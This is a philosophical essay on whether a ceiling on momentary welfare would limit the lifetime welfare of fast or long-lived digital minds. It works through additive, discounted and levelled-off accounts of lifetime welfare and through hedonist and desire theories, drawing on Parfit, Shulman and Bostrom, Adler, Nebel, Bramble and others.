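# Does a ceiling on momentary welfare limit the lifetime welfare of fast or long-lived digital minds?

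## What do fast and long-lived digital minds have to do with limits on welfare?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of in a brain. Philosophers have begun to ask whether such minds could have welfare (how well or badly things go for an individual, for its own sake) and how much they could have. Some doubt that any mind, digital or not, could be vastly better off at a given moment than a flourishing human is at a good one. But a computer might run a mind thousands of times faster than a brain does, and might keep it running for thousands of years. If welfare accumulates over time, a mind that never feels better than a very happy human could still have far more welfare over its life than any human has had.

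### Welfare at a moment and welfare over a life

Momentary welfare is how well someone is doing at a particular time, and lifetime welfare is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. Almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts this distinction. People also talk about periods in between, such as a bad week or a good decade. Bramble's *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* quotes one of many statements of the distinction, Eden Lin's comparison of an eighty-year-old with an infant. The eighty-year-old has accrued much more welfare simply by having lived for eighty years, but she need not be better off today.

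A momentary ceiling would be the highest level of momentary welfare that any possible mind could reach, however large or cleverly built that mind was. Saying that such a ceiling exists is a stronger claim than saying that human brains tire and human pleasures fade.

The effect of such a ceiling on lifetime welfare depends on how the moments of a life combine. David Velleman asks in *Well-Being and Time* whether a good life is "just a string of good years". On the additive view it is, because lifetime welfare is the sum of momentary welfare over the life, or the area under the curve on a graph of momentary welfare against age. Bramble names the hedonists Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley as the view's leading defenders. Many philosophers reject it. Michael Slote counts the prime of life for more than childhood or old age, and Velleman thinks the story of a life matters in a way that no sum of its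 moments captures.

Bramble himself goes further and denies that momentary welfare exists, partly because he thinks that only lifetime welfare matters in itself, and partly because he finds no credible theory of what it would be to fare well at a moment. If he is right, there is nothing for a momentary ceiling to limit, and anyone who thinks that the welfare of digital minds is limited will have to argue about whole lives directly. Bradley replies in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* that what we have reason to care about can differ from what is basic. Someone can think that we ought to compare whole lives and also that the value of a whole life derives from its parts.

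### Why a moment might have a ceiling

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of what makes a life go well into three families: hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list. Perfectionism is a fourth. Each gives some reason to expect a ceiling on momentary welfare, but none of these reasons is conclusive.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. If a pleasure took up all of someone's attention and drove out every other concern, it is hard to see what could be added to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make the main case for extremely well-off digital minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. In a footnote, they raise the possibility that pleasure has such a maximum, but then resist it. They suggest that a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain a greater amount of experience that is already at maximum intensity.

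*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different argument for a ceiling. Nobody has a good account of what makes one person's pleasure more intense than another's, but according to the post, one of the best candidates implies that every mind's greatest pleasure is equally intense. A reader objected that if one person's worst pain is forty times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another person's is only twenty times as intense, no scale can align their best, worst and neutral points all at once. The author agreed that this probably defeats the simplest version of the idea.

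On desire theories, welfare consists in getting what one wants, so someone whose every desire is satisfied seems to have the highest possible welfare. Someone who thinks higher levels are possible might answer that a digital mind could want things more strongly than humans do, but this claim is difficult even to state. Economists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks outcomes and gambles over them. Multiplying all the numbers by ten, or adding fifty to each, does not change the agent's choices, so the numbers cannot be used to tell whether one agent wants something more than another does. Some theorists respond by giving each agent's preferences equal weight, which by definition mostly rules out super-strong desires. Shulman and Bostrom object that a thermostat might then count for as much as a complicated mind.

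Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us whether or not we want them. On this view, momentary welfare would reach its ceiling when every good on the list was fully present. How plausible such a ceiling is seems to depend on the good. Moral virtue might have a maximum. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a digital mind that never does anything wrong, which leaves little room for a better record. Knowledge has no obvious maximum, and neither does achievement if, as one account they cite holds, the best achievements reach a hard goal through ever more intricate nested plans.

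Perfectionists identify welfare with flourishing, the development and exercise of the capacities characteristic of one's kind. A being that fully exercises all of these capacities cannot flourish more as a member of its kind. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious about this theory than about the others they discuss. They expect digital minds to match human flourishing and probably exceed it somewhat, but they find it unclear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

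### The case for super-beneficiaries

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain so much from whatever other people give up that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to them. Parfit called such a creature "a deep impossibility". He imagined the several billion people then alive living on starvation rations while the monster got everything else. Giving them a small part of its resources would relieve a huge amount of misery, so this distribution could be the best only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit thought we cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way", and compared the gap with the one between a human life at its best and an oyster's.

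Parfit did not have the same trouble with large numbers. We can imagine a life that is barely worth living, and to imagine an enormous population of such lives, we only have to suppose that there are very many of them. Parfit was talking about numbers of people, but years look similar in this respect. Someone who can picture one good year can picture ten thousand by supposing that the good years continue. This does not settle whether ten thousand good years in one life add up in the way that ten thousand good lives do.

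Shulman and Bostrom build on this contrast. They replace Nozick's pejorative term with "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being, and argue that the size of a population is only one of several quantities that could make digital minds into super-beneficiaries. They list nine paths:

- **reproductive capacity**: software is quick to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans;
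- **cost of living**: a year of digital life might take far less energy and money than a year of human life;
- **subjective speed**: faster hardware could fit more experience into each calendar year;
- **hedonic skew**: a digital mind could spend more of its time in the pleasant states that humans already know;
- **hedonic range**: it might have pleasures that no human brain can produce;
- **inexpensive preferences**: it could have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars;
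- **preference strength**: it might want things more strongly than humans can;
- **objective-list goods and flourishing**: it might surpass humans in knowledge, virtue or friendship;
- **mind scale**: minds much smaller or much larger than ours may convert resources into welfare more efficiently.

Not all of these paths lead to a very good life. A mind that needs few resources could count as a super-beneficiary even if its life is only modestly good. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues, in a related objection about reproductive capacity, that a large population of digital minds does not show that any one of them benefits more from its resources than a human does. A low enough ceiling on momentary welfare would also rule out hedonic range as a path, along with much of the gain the list attributes to stronger preferences and superhuman goods.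 It would still allow gains from subjective speed, which do not require any moment to be better than a human moment.

The argument for subjective speed starts from hardware. Computer chips run at billions of ticks per second, which Shulman and Bostrom put at millions of times the rate at which human neurons fire. Signals can also travel faster through a computer than along a nerve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, with enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. But clock rate only loosely indicates how fast a mind would think, because that also depends on how many ticks each thought takes and how many operations can run side by side.

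Clock time is what an ordinary clock travelling with the mind would measure. Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, which most writers take to increase in proportion to processing speed. A mind's speed factor is the number of subjective years it is said to live per calendar year. Eighty subjective years would take about 29 days at a speed factor of 1,000 and about 42 minutes at a speed factor of a million.

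Running a digital mind faster costs more money. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human, after which each further increase would be more expensive. A digital mind with savings could still buy more subjective years in a way that no rich human can. Shulman and Bostrom think that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being someone gains from extra life.

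In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that the subjective duration of an experience is its clock time multiplied by the speed of computation, and that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience, in the same quantity. On this view, speeding up a fixed program makes the life it generates end sooner without adding anything to it. Any gain comes from using the time saved to run more of the life. They put these propositions forward very tentatively, and Mogensen (2025) disputes the use of subjective time as a measure of welfare.

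Longer duration, the other way time could matter, is not listed separately among the nine paths. It comes up under hedonic skew, where Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineered minds could enjoy pleasures that last much longer than ours. Human pleasure is tied to what helped our ancestors reproduce, and hunger, boredom and tolerance cut it short. A designer could weaken those mechanisms. One concern in the forum post is that a mind that never tires of one pleasure might get stuck on it, which would be bad if a good life needs a balance of different goods. Long life itself comes up under cost of living, in the remark that digital minds need not age.

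That remark shouldn't be taken as a prediction that digital minds will live long, because the same paper describes economic pressure toward short lives. If a firm can erase a mind and immediately run a newer, more productive one on the same hardware, it has a reason to do so often. The result could be huge numbers of minds that were capable of very long lives but had very short ones.

### Will there be any such minds?

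People disagree about whether any digital mind exists or ever will, and about what would count as one. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a looser definition that does not require experience, and points out that a digital mind might have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. On a desire theory, such a system might have welfare. Caviola and Saad's respondents mostly thought this unlikely, giving a median probability of 10% to the claim that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience.

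In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey covered only digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that one will eventually be created. The median probabilities of this happening were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important.

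The same respondents were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad defined a super-beneficiary as a digital mind with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, a test of individual capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's test was efficiency. They told respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked what share of all digital welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years later. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common answer was 0%.

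Some respondents thought that ten years was too short, or saw no commercial reason to build such a mind. Others doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, and a few questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. But some argued that fast hardware could produce that much welfare from experiences of ordinary intensity. The low median is weak evidence against large lifetime totals, since a respondent could give a low estimate because they doubted the timetable or the commercial incentive, while accepting everything that Shulman and Bostrom say about speed.

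The respondents who found the comparison meaningless were probably thinking of intensity, as Parfit was when he gave up on imagining a utility monster. Even if momentary welfare can go no higher than the best moments of a human life, a mind that stays near that ceiling for a century of clock time, at a speed factor of 1,000, lives through 100,000 subjective years. Can we conclude anything about how good its whole life can be from a ceiling on each moment?

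## Does a limit at each moment limit the total?

On the additive view it does not. Suppose that momentary welfare can never rise above a ceiling of M units per subjective year. A mind with speed factor s that lasts for T calendar years lives through s × T subjective years, and none of those years can add more than M. Its lifetime welfare is therefore at most

M × s × T

A ceiling on momentary welfare sets a finite maximum for the lifetime welfare of any particular life. But no single maximum holds for every possible life, since a mind that runs fast enough or lasts long enough can exceed any proposed figure. Momentary welfare is like a car's speed, and lifetime welfare is like the distance it covers. A speed limit restricts how far the car can go in an hour, but the car can still cover any distance if it drives for long enough.

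If the ceiling is 10 units per subjective year, a human who stays at level 7 for 80 years accumulates 560 units, and one who spent all 80 years at the ceiling would accumulate 800. A digital mind at level 7 that runs 1,000 times faster for 80 calendar years accumulates 560,000, although no moment of its life is better than the human's. Even at level 1, it would accumulate 80,000 units and pass 800 before the end of its first calendar year. A mind at level 7 that ran no faster than a brain would also reach 560,000 if it lasted 80,000 years. Similarly, even if no moment can be worse than −10, there is no limit to how bad a life can be in total if it goes on for long enough.

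When welfare is capped at each subjective moment, the most a mind can gain per clock second still rises with its speed. With M at 10, a human can gain at most 10 units in a calendar year, while a mind with a speed factor of 1,000 can gain 10,000. On a graph of welfare against calendar age, the fast mind's curve would run far above 10 and appear to exceed the ceiling, though the mind is never better off at any moment than a very happy human. Anyone who wants to limit every mind to 10 units per calendar year needs a different principle, and has to explain why an experience should count for a thousandth as much because it happened on faster hardware.

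### Limits in physics and limits in value

Someone who thinks that lifetime welfare must be bounded could cap the lifespan, deny that speed adds time that matters, or replace the sum with something else. Capping the lifespan is not enough by itself. If no mind could last more than 1,000 calendar years but speed had no limit, M × s × T would still have no limit. Denying that speed adds time that matters is not enough either, because it removes s from the formula but T can still grow. To get a bound, a defender of the additive view has to limit both the lifespan and the contribution of speed.

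Physics presumably limits both a mind's speed and its lifespan, since no computer can run infinitely fast and no mind will have unlimited energy. Suppose these limits allow a single mind at most a billion subjective years. With a ceiling of 10 units per subjective year, its lifetime welfare can't exceed 10 billion units. That is 12.5 million times the most a human could accumulate in 80 years.

A physical limit is also the wrong kind of bound for anyone who thinks a life can contain only so much good. It restricts how much life a mind can get, but it doesn't make the next year worth less than the last for a mind that could have it. An evaluative limit would mean that beyond some point further good years add less and less, or nothing, even in a universe with endless energy.

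Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, gives an example of a physical bound. To examine how governments should value policies that prevent early deaths, he models every life as a fixed number of periods and marks any periods after death as "Dead". In this model, a ceiling on welfare in each period would limit the total. But the number of periods is fixed because humans do not live very long, and the model does not imply that a longer life would be worth no more.

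### Making later years count for less

One way to replace the plain sum is to give later years less weight. Economists often do this when they model how people value their own futures. Suppose that each year of a life counts 0.99 times as much as the year before. A life at level 7 is then worth

7 + (7 × 0.99) + (7 × 0.99²) + …

and however long it lasts, the total can never exceed 7 ÷ 0.01 = 700. After n years it is 700 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which comes to about 387 for 80 years. A human lifetime would already contain more than half of all the welfare that a life at that level could ever contain. No life under a ceiling of 10 could be worth more than 1,000.

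This works only if the years are subjective. If the weights were based on calendar years, a mind with a speed factor of 1,000 would collect 7,000 units in its first year, before any discount applied. Its limit would be 700,000, and faster minds would have higher limits.

The weights also have to shrink quickly enough for the total to have a limit. If the second year counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter and so on, the weights would fall towards zero but the total would keep growing without limit, though very slowly. At level 7, 80 years would be worth about 35 units and 80,000 years about 83. So someone who finds it absurd that a digital mind could have a thousand times the lifetime welfare of a human doesn't strictly need a limit on the total, because slow growth would be enough to avoid that result.

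The trouble with any such scheme is that sufficiently late years count for almost nothing. With a factor of 0.99, year 1,000 counts about 1/23,000 as much as the first year. A year of torture at level −10 would then subtract only as much as 33 minutes at level 7 would have added in the first year. A mind that spent 999 years at level 7 and was then tortured forever would have a life worth about 699.93 units, compared with 700 for a life of endless happiness and 387 for the human. A mind with a speed factor of 1,000 would reach year 1,000 at the end of its first calendar year, so anything that happened to it afterwards would hardly count.

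Adler objects to the discount even in lives of ordinary length. If two lives differ only in the order of a better year and a worse year, the discount implies that the life with the better year first is better, and he sees no reason why it would be. Philosophers who think order matters usually prefer lives that improve. He calls the opposite view "downright weird" and knows of no one who holds it except those who base welfare on people's preferences.

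Adler leaves the question more open for preference theorists. If someone prefers to have her best years early, a theory that defers to her preferences may have to discount later goods in her case but not in other people's. But Adler suspects that many such preferences would not survive reflection, and he warns against inferring them from behaviour. Someone who takes the better option now may be giving extra weight to the present when she decides, without thinking that early goods make a life better. A discount that depends on each person's preferences could not support a general limit anyway, since a digital mind might not prefer early goods.

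### Letting the total level off

Lifetime welfare can also be bounded without favouring early years, by adding up momentary welfare in the usual way and then applying a function that levels off as the sum grows. For example, the function could convert a sum S to 1,000 × S / (|S| + 1,000), which approaches 1,000 as lives get better and −1,000 as they get worse, without reaching either. The table applies this rule and the 0.99 discount to the lives described above.

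| Life | Plain sum | Each year counts 0.99 times the one before | Levelled-off sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human at level 7 for 80 years | 560 | 387 | 359 |
| Digital mind at level 7 for 80,000 subjective years | 560,000 | 700 | 998 |
| Digital mind at level 1 for 80,000 subjective years | 80,000 | 100 | 988 |

The levelled-off sum doesn't depend on when the good years come, but it makes the value of a day depend on everything else in the life. An extra day at level 7 is worth about 130,000 times as much to the human as to the digital mind at level 7. Similarly, a year of torture at −10 would lower the human's figure by about 4 and the digital mind's by about 0.00003. So the problem about torture remains. The discount gives little weight to torture that comes late, and the levelled-off sum gives little weight to torture in a life that contains a great deal of happiness.

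The levelled-off sum ranks the three lives, and any others, in the same order as the plain sum, because a larger sum always gives a larger result. (The discount does change the order, putting the human above the digital mind at level 1.) If the only facts about lifetime welfare were which lives are better than others, there would be no fact about whether it levels off, and so none about whether it is bounded. The claim that it is bounded needs facts about how much better one life is than another.

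Gambles might provide such facts. Suppose someone can have a human life worth 560 for certain, or take a gamble between a fast life worth 560,000 and a life worth nothing. The gamble is better by the plain sums if the chance of the fast life is above one in 1,000, but by the levelled-off figures only if it is above about 36%. Adler assumes what he calls the Bernoulli axiom, that the same numbers measure differences in well-being and rank gambles. Given that assumption, if she is right to refuse a 10% chance of the fast life, that is some evidence that lifetime welfare does not grow in proportion to the sum. Without the assumption, she might be right to refuse only because it is right to be cautious.

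### Why add at all?

The additive view belongs to a family of views that Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, calls atomistic. Atomists accept three claims: welfare at a moment is more basic than welfare over a longer period, how well off someone is at a time depends only on what is going on at that time, and the order of good and bad times makes no difference when we combine them. Atomists don't have to add up the moments. Raibley points out that averaging them ignores their order too, and an average can't exceed the ceiling. The levelled-off sum also fits all three claims.

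The view is additive because of a stronger commitment, which Raibley describes in his account of Fred Feldman's hedonism. Feldman builds the value of a life out of very small facts, such as Jones's being happy to degree 12 at noon on a certain day. If such a fact has a value of n, it must make things exactly n units better for Jones, whatever else his life contains, so equal pleasures cannot add less and less to the total as they accumulate. This independence is also a large part of the additive view's appeal. If an hour of pleasure is good because of what it is like, it is hard to see why it should be worth less because of pleasures nine centuries earlier.

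But Feldman leaves room to adjust the view. If undeserved happiness turned out to be worthless, he would say that happiness alone was never one of the basic facts, and that the basic facts include whether the happiness is deserved. Someone who thinks the thousandth repetition of a pleasure is worth nothing could similarly say that the basic good is pleasure of a kind one has not already had. Welfare would still be a sum, but someone who lived long enough might run out of new kinds of pleasure to add to it.

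Adler reports that John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), finds "no solid basis" for the additive view but adopts it as a useful working assumption. Broome's best-known argument in this area is against the separability of times, the idea that we can value a history by working out how good each moment is for everyone alive then and combining the results. Suppose one person lives for 80 years at level 7 in one history, while in another, two people live for 40 years each at level 7, one after the other. Both histories have one person at level 7 at every moment, so anyone who treats times as separable has to call them equally good. Broome thinks the single long life is better, because it is better for a given amount of good time to go to fewer people who live longer.

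This argument is about dividing time between people. It is compatible with adding welfare within each life, but it goes against the levelled-off sum. If welfare adds across people, levelling off makes a thousand human lives at level 7 worth far more together than a single life of the same 80,000 years, whereas Broome's preference for longevity favours the single life.

Adler uses the additive form because it is easier to work with. If a person can be in any of ten conditions each year, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of conditions for a life of 80 years. Someone who adds up the value of each year only has to decide how good each of the ten conditions is, rather than compare whole sequences. That is a good reason to add when evaluating safety regulations, but not a reason to think that 80,000 years at level 1 are worth 80,000 units.

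He also sets out a weaker principle, monotonicity, that is harder to deny. If two lives last equally long, and one is at least as good at every time and better at some, it is the better life. Since the principle only compares lives of the same length, it leaves open whether a longer life is better. As a compromise for those who care about order, Adler suggests grouping months into years, letting the order of months affect how good a year is, and then adding the years. This does not bring back a limit either, because enough years will take the total past any figure as long as a typical year adds some fixed positive amount.

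### What a sum of welfare would have to be

In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks what it would take for welfare to have a sum. We can always add numbers, but the result may not represent anything. Two objects at 2°C do not have a combined temperature of 4°C. Length is different, because laying two rods end to end corresponds to adding their lengths.

Nebel considers treating stretches of life like rods. We join two stretches by supposing that someone lives through one and then the other. Where no single life could contain both, as with Joan of Arc's last moments and a piece of Jerry Garcia's childhood, we use substitutes that are equally good to live through. "At least as long as" becomes "at least as good to live through as". Stretches of life then have values that we can add, in the way we add lengths, if and only if five conditions hold:

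- Transitivity: if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
- Completeness: of any two stretches, one is at least as good as the other.
- Weak associativity: joining a to the combination of b and c is just as good as joining the combination of a and b to c.
- Independence: a is at least as good as b exactly when it remains so after we add the same stretch to both, whether before or after.
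- The Archimedean condition: if a is better than b, then for any c and d there is some number n such that n copies of a followed by c are at least as good as n copies of b followed by d.

If all five conditions hold, only the unit is left to choose. They also imply that if one year has a positive value, n copies of it have n times that value, and n can grow without limit. So anyone who thinks that lifetime welfare is a sum in this sense, and that we can always join stretches of life into longer ones, has already ruled out an evaluative limit.

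The 0.99 discount violates Independence. Suppose a short stretch and a long one are equally good, and we add the same happy year after each. The happy year comes later in the life with the long stretch, so it counts for less there, and the two lives are no longer equally good. The levelled-off sum satisfies all five conditions, because they concern only the ranking of stretches, and it ranks stretches in the same order as the plain sum. Nebel makes a related point that we can rank people by the logarithm of their height in inches or in metres and get the same order, but that doesn't show that a person's height has a logarithm. A defender of levelling off therefore needs something like the evidence from gambles to show that her figures are more than a relabelling of the sum.

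Nebel accepts the first three conditions for stretches of life, though he grants that Completeness is controversial. He doubts Independence and the Archimedean condition. Working for years to become an astronaut and then becoming one may be better than spending equally good years on something else before the same success, but Independence rules this out. The Archimedean condition implies that enough barely worthwhile time would outweigh any life, however wonderful. He also looks for ways to add welfare across people without requiring that it add up within a life, but finds that these bring controversial assumptions too. He concludes only that we can't take sums of welfare for granted.

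Adding up welfare also requires a true zero. In Nebel's scheme, zero is the value of a stretch that makes a life neither better nor worse when we add it. We can't set it by convention, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing point of water. Mistakes about the zero are much more serious for fast minds. Suppose the true zero is the level we have been calling 2. The human at level 7 is then 5 units above zero, and her total falls from 560 to 400. The digital mind at level 1 is one unit below zero, so a life that seemed over 140 times as good as the human's is in fact terrible, with a total of −80,000 instead of 80,000.

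### If only whole lives can go well

A ceiling on momentary welfare also presupposes that there are facts about how well off someone is at a moment. Adler thinks such facts are hard to find on many theories of well-being. If Ahmed could spend a moment either adopting one goal or working towards another, we might ask which would leave him better off at that moment in terms of achievement. Adler thinks there is no answer until we know whether he goes on to reach the goal, just as the words "Richard Nixon" are neither true nor false until someone finishes the sentence. Knowledge and close relationships raise the same problem, but simple pleasures and pains do not.

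One might reply that only goods like pleasure count at a moment, and that achievement counts only over longer periods. On this view, momentary welfare leaves out part of what makes a life good. A ceiling on momentary welfare would not limit the value that achievements add, so a life could be worth more than M × s × T. Even a human life under a ceiling of 10 could be worth more than 800.

The other option is to let later events affect how well off Ahmed is now. Adler finds this very counterintuitive. He also thinks that once some other times count, it is hard to say why they shouldn't all count, and then a judgement about Ahmed's welfare at a moment becomes a judgement about his whole life. He concludes that ethics should compare lifetimes instead of moments. He also argues from fairness that taking something from one person to benefit another is different from asking someone to make a sacrifice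 for her own later good, and that comparing only moments treats these alike. Both arguments are about whether to compare lifetimes or moments. Someone could accept them while holding any view about how a lifetime gets its value, so neither supports adding up momentary welfare to get lifetime welfare.

Bramble goes further and denies that momentary welfare exists, partly on the grounds that only lifetime welfare matters in itself. If he is right, M does not measure anything. Sceptics about digital welfare then cannot appeal to a ceiling on momentary welfare, and nobody can argue for enormous totals by multiplying a modest momentary level by a very long time.

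Bramble argues that if momentary welfare mattered in itself, we could make someone very fortunate by giving them a great many extra moments of very slight pleasure, which he finds highly implausible. But this seems to be a stronger objection to adding up momentary welfare than to momentary welfare itself. Someone could believe that the slight pleasures make each moment a little better but add up to very little, as they would under a steep enough discount.

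An 80-year life contains roughly 2.5 billion seconds. According to another argument, if each second, each pair of seconds and each longer period mattered in its own right, a person would have absurdly more welfare than anyone supposes. Bradley replies in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* that this counts the same pleasures repeatedly. On his view, times and lives both get their value from the same basic goods, and we should count each good once. The formula also avoids this problem, because it counts each subjective year once and does not add the decades as well.

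Bradley also thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Bramble allows that a stubbed toe can be bad for someone at a certain time, in the sense that the pain it causes then makes her life as a whole worse. This allows us to define a kind of momentary welfare as the contribution that events at a moment make to the value of the whole life. A ceiling could then limit that contribution, and if the contributions add, M × s × T would again be the most that a life could be worth.

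But how much an experience adds to a whole life can depend on what else is in that life. Bramble describes someone who has watched a favourite sitcom so often that she knows every line. She still giggles, but he supposes that the experience adds nothing to her life as a whole because nothing in it is new. If pleasures work like that, a digital mind could spend 80,000 subjective years on such evenings and be no better off, over its whole life, than it was after the first few.

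## On which theories of well-being does more time mean more welfare?

Bramble's sitcom fan still enjoys her thousandth evening of watching, and for a simple hedonist that is enough to make the evening good for her. The usual rule comes from Jeremy Bentham, as Bostrom explains in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*. A pleasure that lasts twice as long as another is twice as good, if the two are equally intense and otherwise alike. So a hedonist can multiply a pleasure's intensity by its duration, and the product has no upper limit unless she also requires, as Bramble does, that a pleasure bring something new to the life.

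Under hedonism, whether a digital mind's speed affects its lifetime welfare depends on whether the duration of pleasure and pain should be measured in clock time or subjective time. That depends on why a longer pain is worse or a longer pleasure better.

### How long does a satisfied desire count?

A pleasure has a duration, but it is harder to say how long a satisfied desire lasts. On most desire theories, a desire is satisfied if what the person wants is the case, whether or not she feels satisfied or even finds out. Someone might want something for ten years and get it long after she has stopped wanting it. Desire theorists disagree about when she benefits, and some think she doesn't benefit at all.

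*Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (Dorsey 2011) compares several views of when we benefit from a satisfied desire. On Chris Heathwood's view, concurrentism, a desire is satisfied only if we get what we want while we still want it. How good a time is for us then depends on which things we both want and have at that time. Dorsey thinks we benefit at every time we have the desire, even if what we want happens much later.

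Suppose a digital mind wants a certain conjecture to be proved, and goes on wanting this for 10,000 years. If the proof comes on the first day, the mind benefits throughout on both views. If the proof comes only on the last day, the mind benefits for one day on Heathwood's view and for 10,000 years on Dorsey's.

Dorsey starts from the view, which most desire theorists accept, that we can benefit from things we never experience. A parent who wants her children to flourish is better off if they do, even if they live abroad and she never hears about it. If distance in space doesn't matter, Dorsey sees no good reason for distance in time to matter. Ben Bradley objects that this gets sacrifice wrong. Suppose Kate practises the piano all September for a concert at the end of the month. Bradley finds it strange to think that her success retroactively makes the weeks of practice better for her. Dorsey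 replies that she still gave up evenings with friends, and that it begs the question to insist that those weeks couldn't have gone well because they felt like a slog.

Dorsey also considers a case in which counting a desire's duration seems to give the wrong result. At 30, someone wants never to get Alzheimer's disease. In one life she gets it at 50, in another at 79, and in both she loses the desire when the disease begins and dies at 80. Her frustrated desire lasts 49 years in the second life instead of 20, which seems to make that life worse. Dorsey answers that people normally want any such illness to be short, and that the illness frustrates many other desires. Setting those facts aside, he accepts that the second life is worse in one respect. He says longer-held desires matter more because they affect more times in a life.

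Knowing when someone benefits does not tell us how much she benefits in total. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* (Forcehimes 2019) describes someone who wants her country to lead the all-time Olympic medal table. Her country leads from Tuesday to Friday. Suppose that she benefits on all four days and that her desire has strength 12. We could spread 12 units of benefit over the four days, at 3 a day, or give her 12 units every day, for a total of 48. Her total benefit increases with the number of days her country leads only if we use the second method.

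Forcehimes finds problems with both ways of assigning a satisfied desire's value to days. If a fixed total is divided among the days a person has the desire, her death can improve the days before it. A desire worth 12 units gives her 3 units a day if she has it from Tuesday to Friday, but 6 a day if she dies on Wednesday night. If the desire instead counts in full every day, very weak desires can become enormously valuable. A five-year-old who forms a desire of strength 1 that we are not alone in the universe, and keeps it until she dies at 75, gets over 25,000 units if we are not alone.

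Forcehimes raises this second objection against a view that Eden Lin proposed but did not endorse, on which a benefit can continue after the desire has gone. On that view, the child would get the same 25,000 units even if she lost interest the next day. Forcehimes says the objection does not apply to views like Dorsey's, where the benefit ends with the desire. But someone who finds the total itself absurd will find the totals for digital minds even more absurd. The mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars would get 3.65 million units over 10,000 years from a desire of strength 1.

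The alternative is to count each satisfied desire once, in proportion to its strength, without assigning the benefit to particular times. Bostrom argues against this with a case about painting a wall. Alice and Bob exist for two hours each. Alice wants the wall to be yellow the whole time, while Bob wants it blue for an hour and then green for an hour. The wall is painted one colour after both have died. If duration doesn't matter, all three colours are equally good. Bostrom thinks yellow is best, because it would give Alice everything she wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half. Counting each desire once would also give Bob twice Alice's capacity for welfare merely because he changes his mind.

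This case leaves open whether a desire's weight depends on how many hours it is held or on how much of a life it fills, because Alice and Bob live equally long and Alice held her desire for her whole life, while Bob held each of his for half of one. If the share of a life is what counts, a lifelong desire has the same weight whether the life lasts 80 years or 10,000. Another of Bostrom's cases is harder for this view to explain. Alice again wants yellow for all two hours of her life, while 120 other people live for one minute each, one after another, and each wants a different colour. If all lifelong desires counted equally, yellow would be no better than the first person's colour. Yet yellow satisfies as much desire as that colour in the first minute, and more in every minute after it. Bostrom concludes that the weight of a desire is proportional to how long someone holds it, other things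 being equal.

Long lives might contain even more welfare than this, because most of us also want our future desires to be satisfied. Satisfying a desire that a mind has at age 500 also satisfies the concern it had at 100 and 200 for its future self, so later desires carry extra weight. If people care less about the distant future, as economists usually assume, Bostrom thinks the extra weight of each desire levels off after roughly a human lifespan. Total welfare would still keep growing with the number of years.

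Bostrom measures the duration of desires in subjective time. If clock time counted, a digital mind could make any desire as weighty as it liked by being switched off for long enough. He thinks a slow digital mind is like a fast one that pauses between steps, and that its desires should count for less. For a mind with a speed factor of 1,000, those four days at the top of the medal table would last nearly eleven subjective years. If we count each satisfied desire once, speed doesn't change a desire's value, though a faster mind may have time for more desires.

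Desires that we have but aren't thinking about are a problem for this measure. Bostrom points out that it would be odd if someone's wish to visit the moon counted while he dreamed about chess but not while he slept without dreaming. He takes seriously the view that only active desires count. If that view is right, then for a mind that wants something for 10,000 years but thinks about it for ten minutes a day, only about 69 years of the desire count.

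Giving weight to duration also means that an old desire can outweigh a newer one. Bostrom imagines a sailor who wanted all his life to be buried at sea, but in his last week decided he wanted to be buried beside his wife. He suggests that the later desire may be better informed, or may show what the sailor really wanted. If neither is true, Bostrom accepts that someone who only wants to maximise desire-satisfaction should bury him at sea. If a mind changed its plans after 9,000 years, the new desire could take thousands of years to outweigh the old one.

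### Desires about a whole life

*An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (Heathwood 2020) explains Parfit's distinction between summative desire theories, which add up the values of all satisfied and frustrated desires, and global theories, which count only desires about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Parfit thought desire theorists should accept a global theory, and so ignore most desires. In his example, you take a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You always have a dose to hand, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. On a summative theory the drug makes your life better every day, but most people would prefer not to take it.

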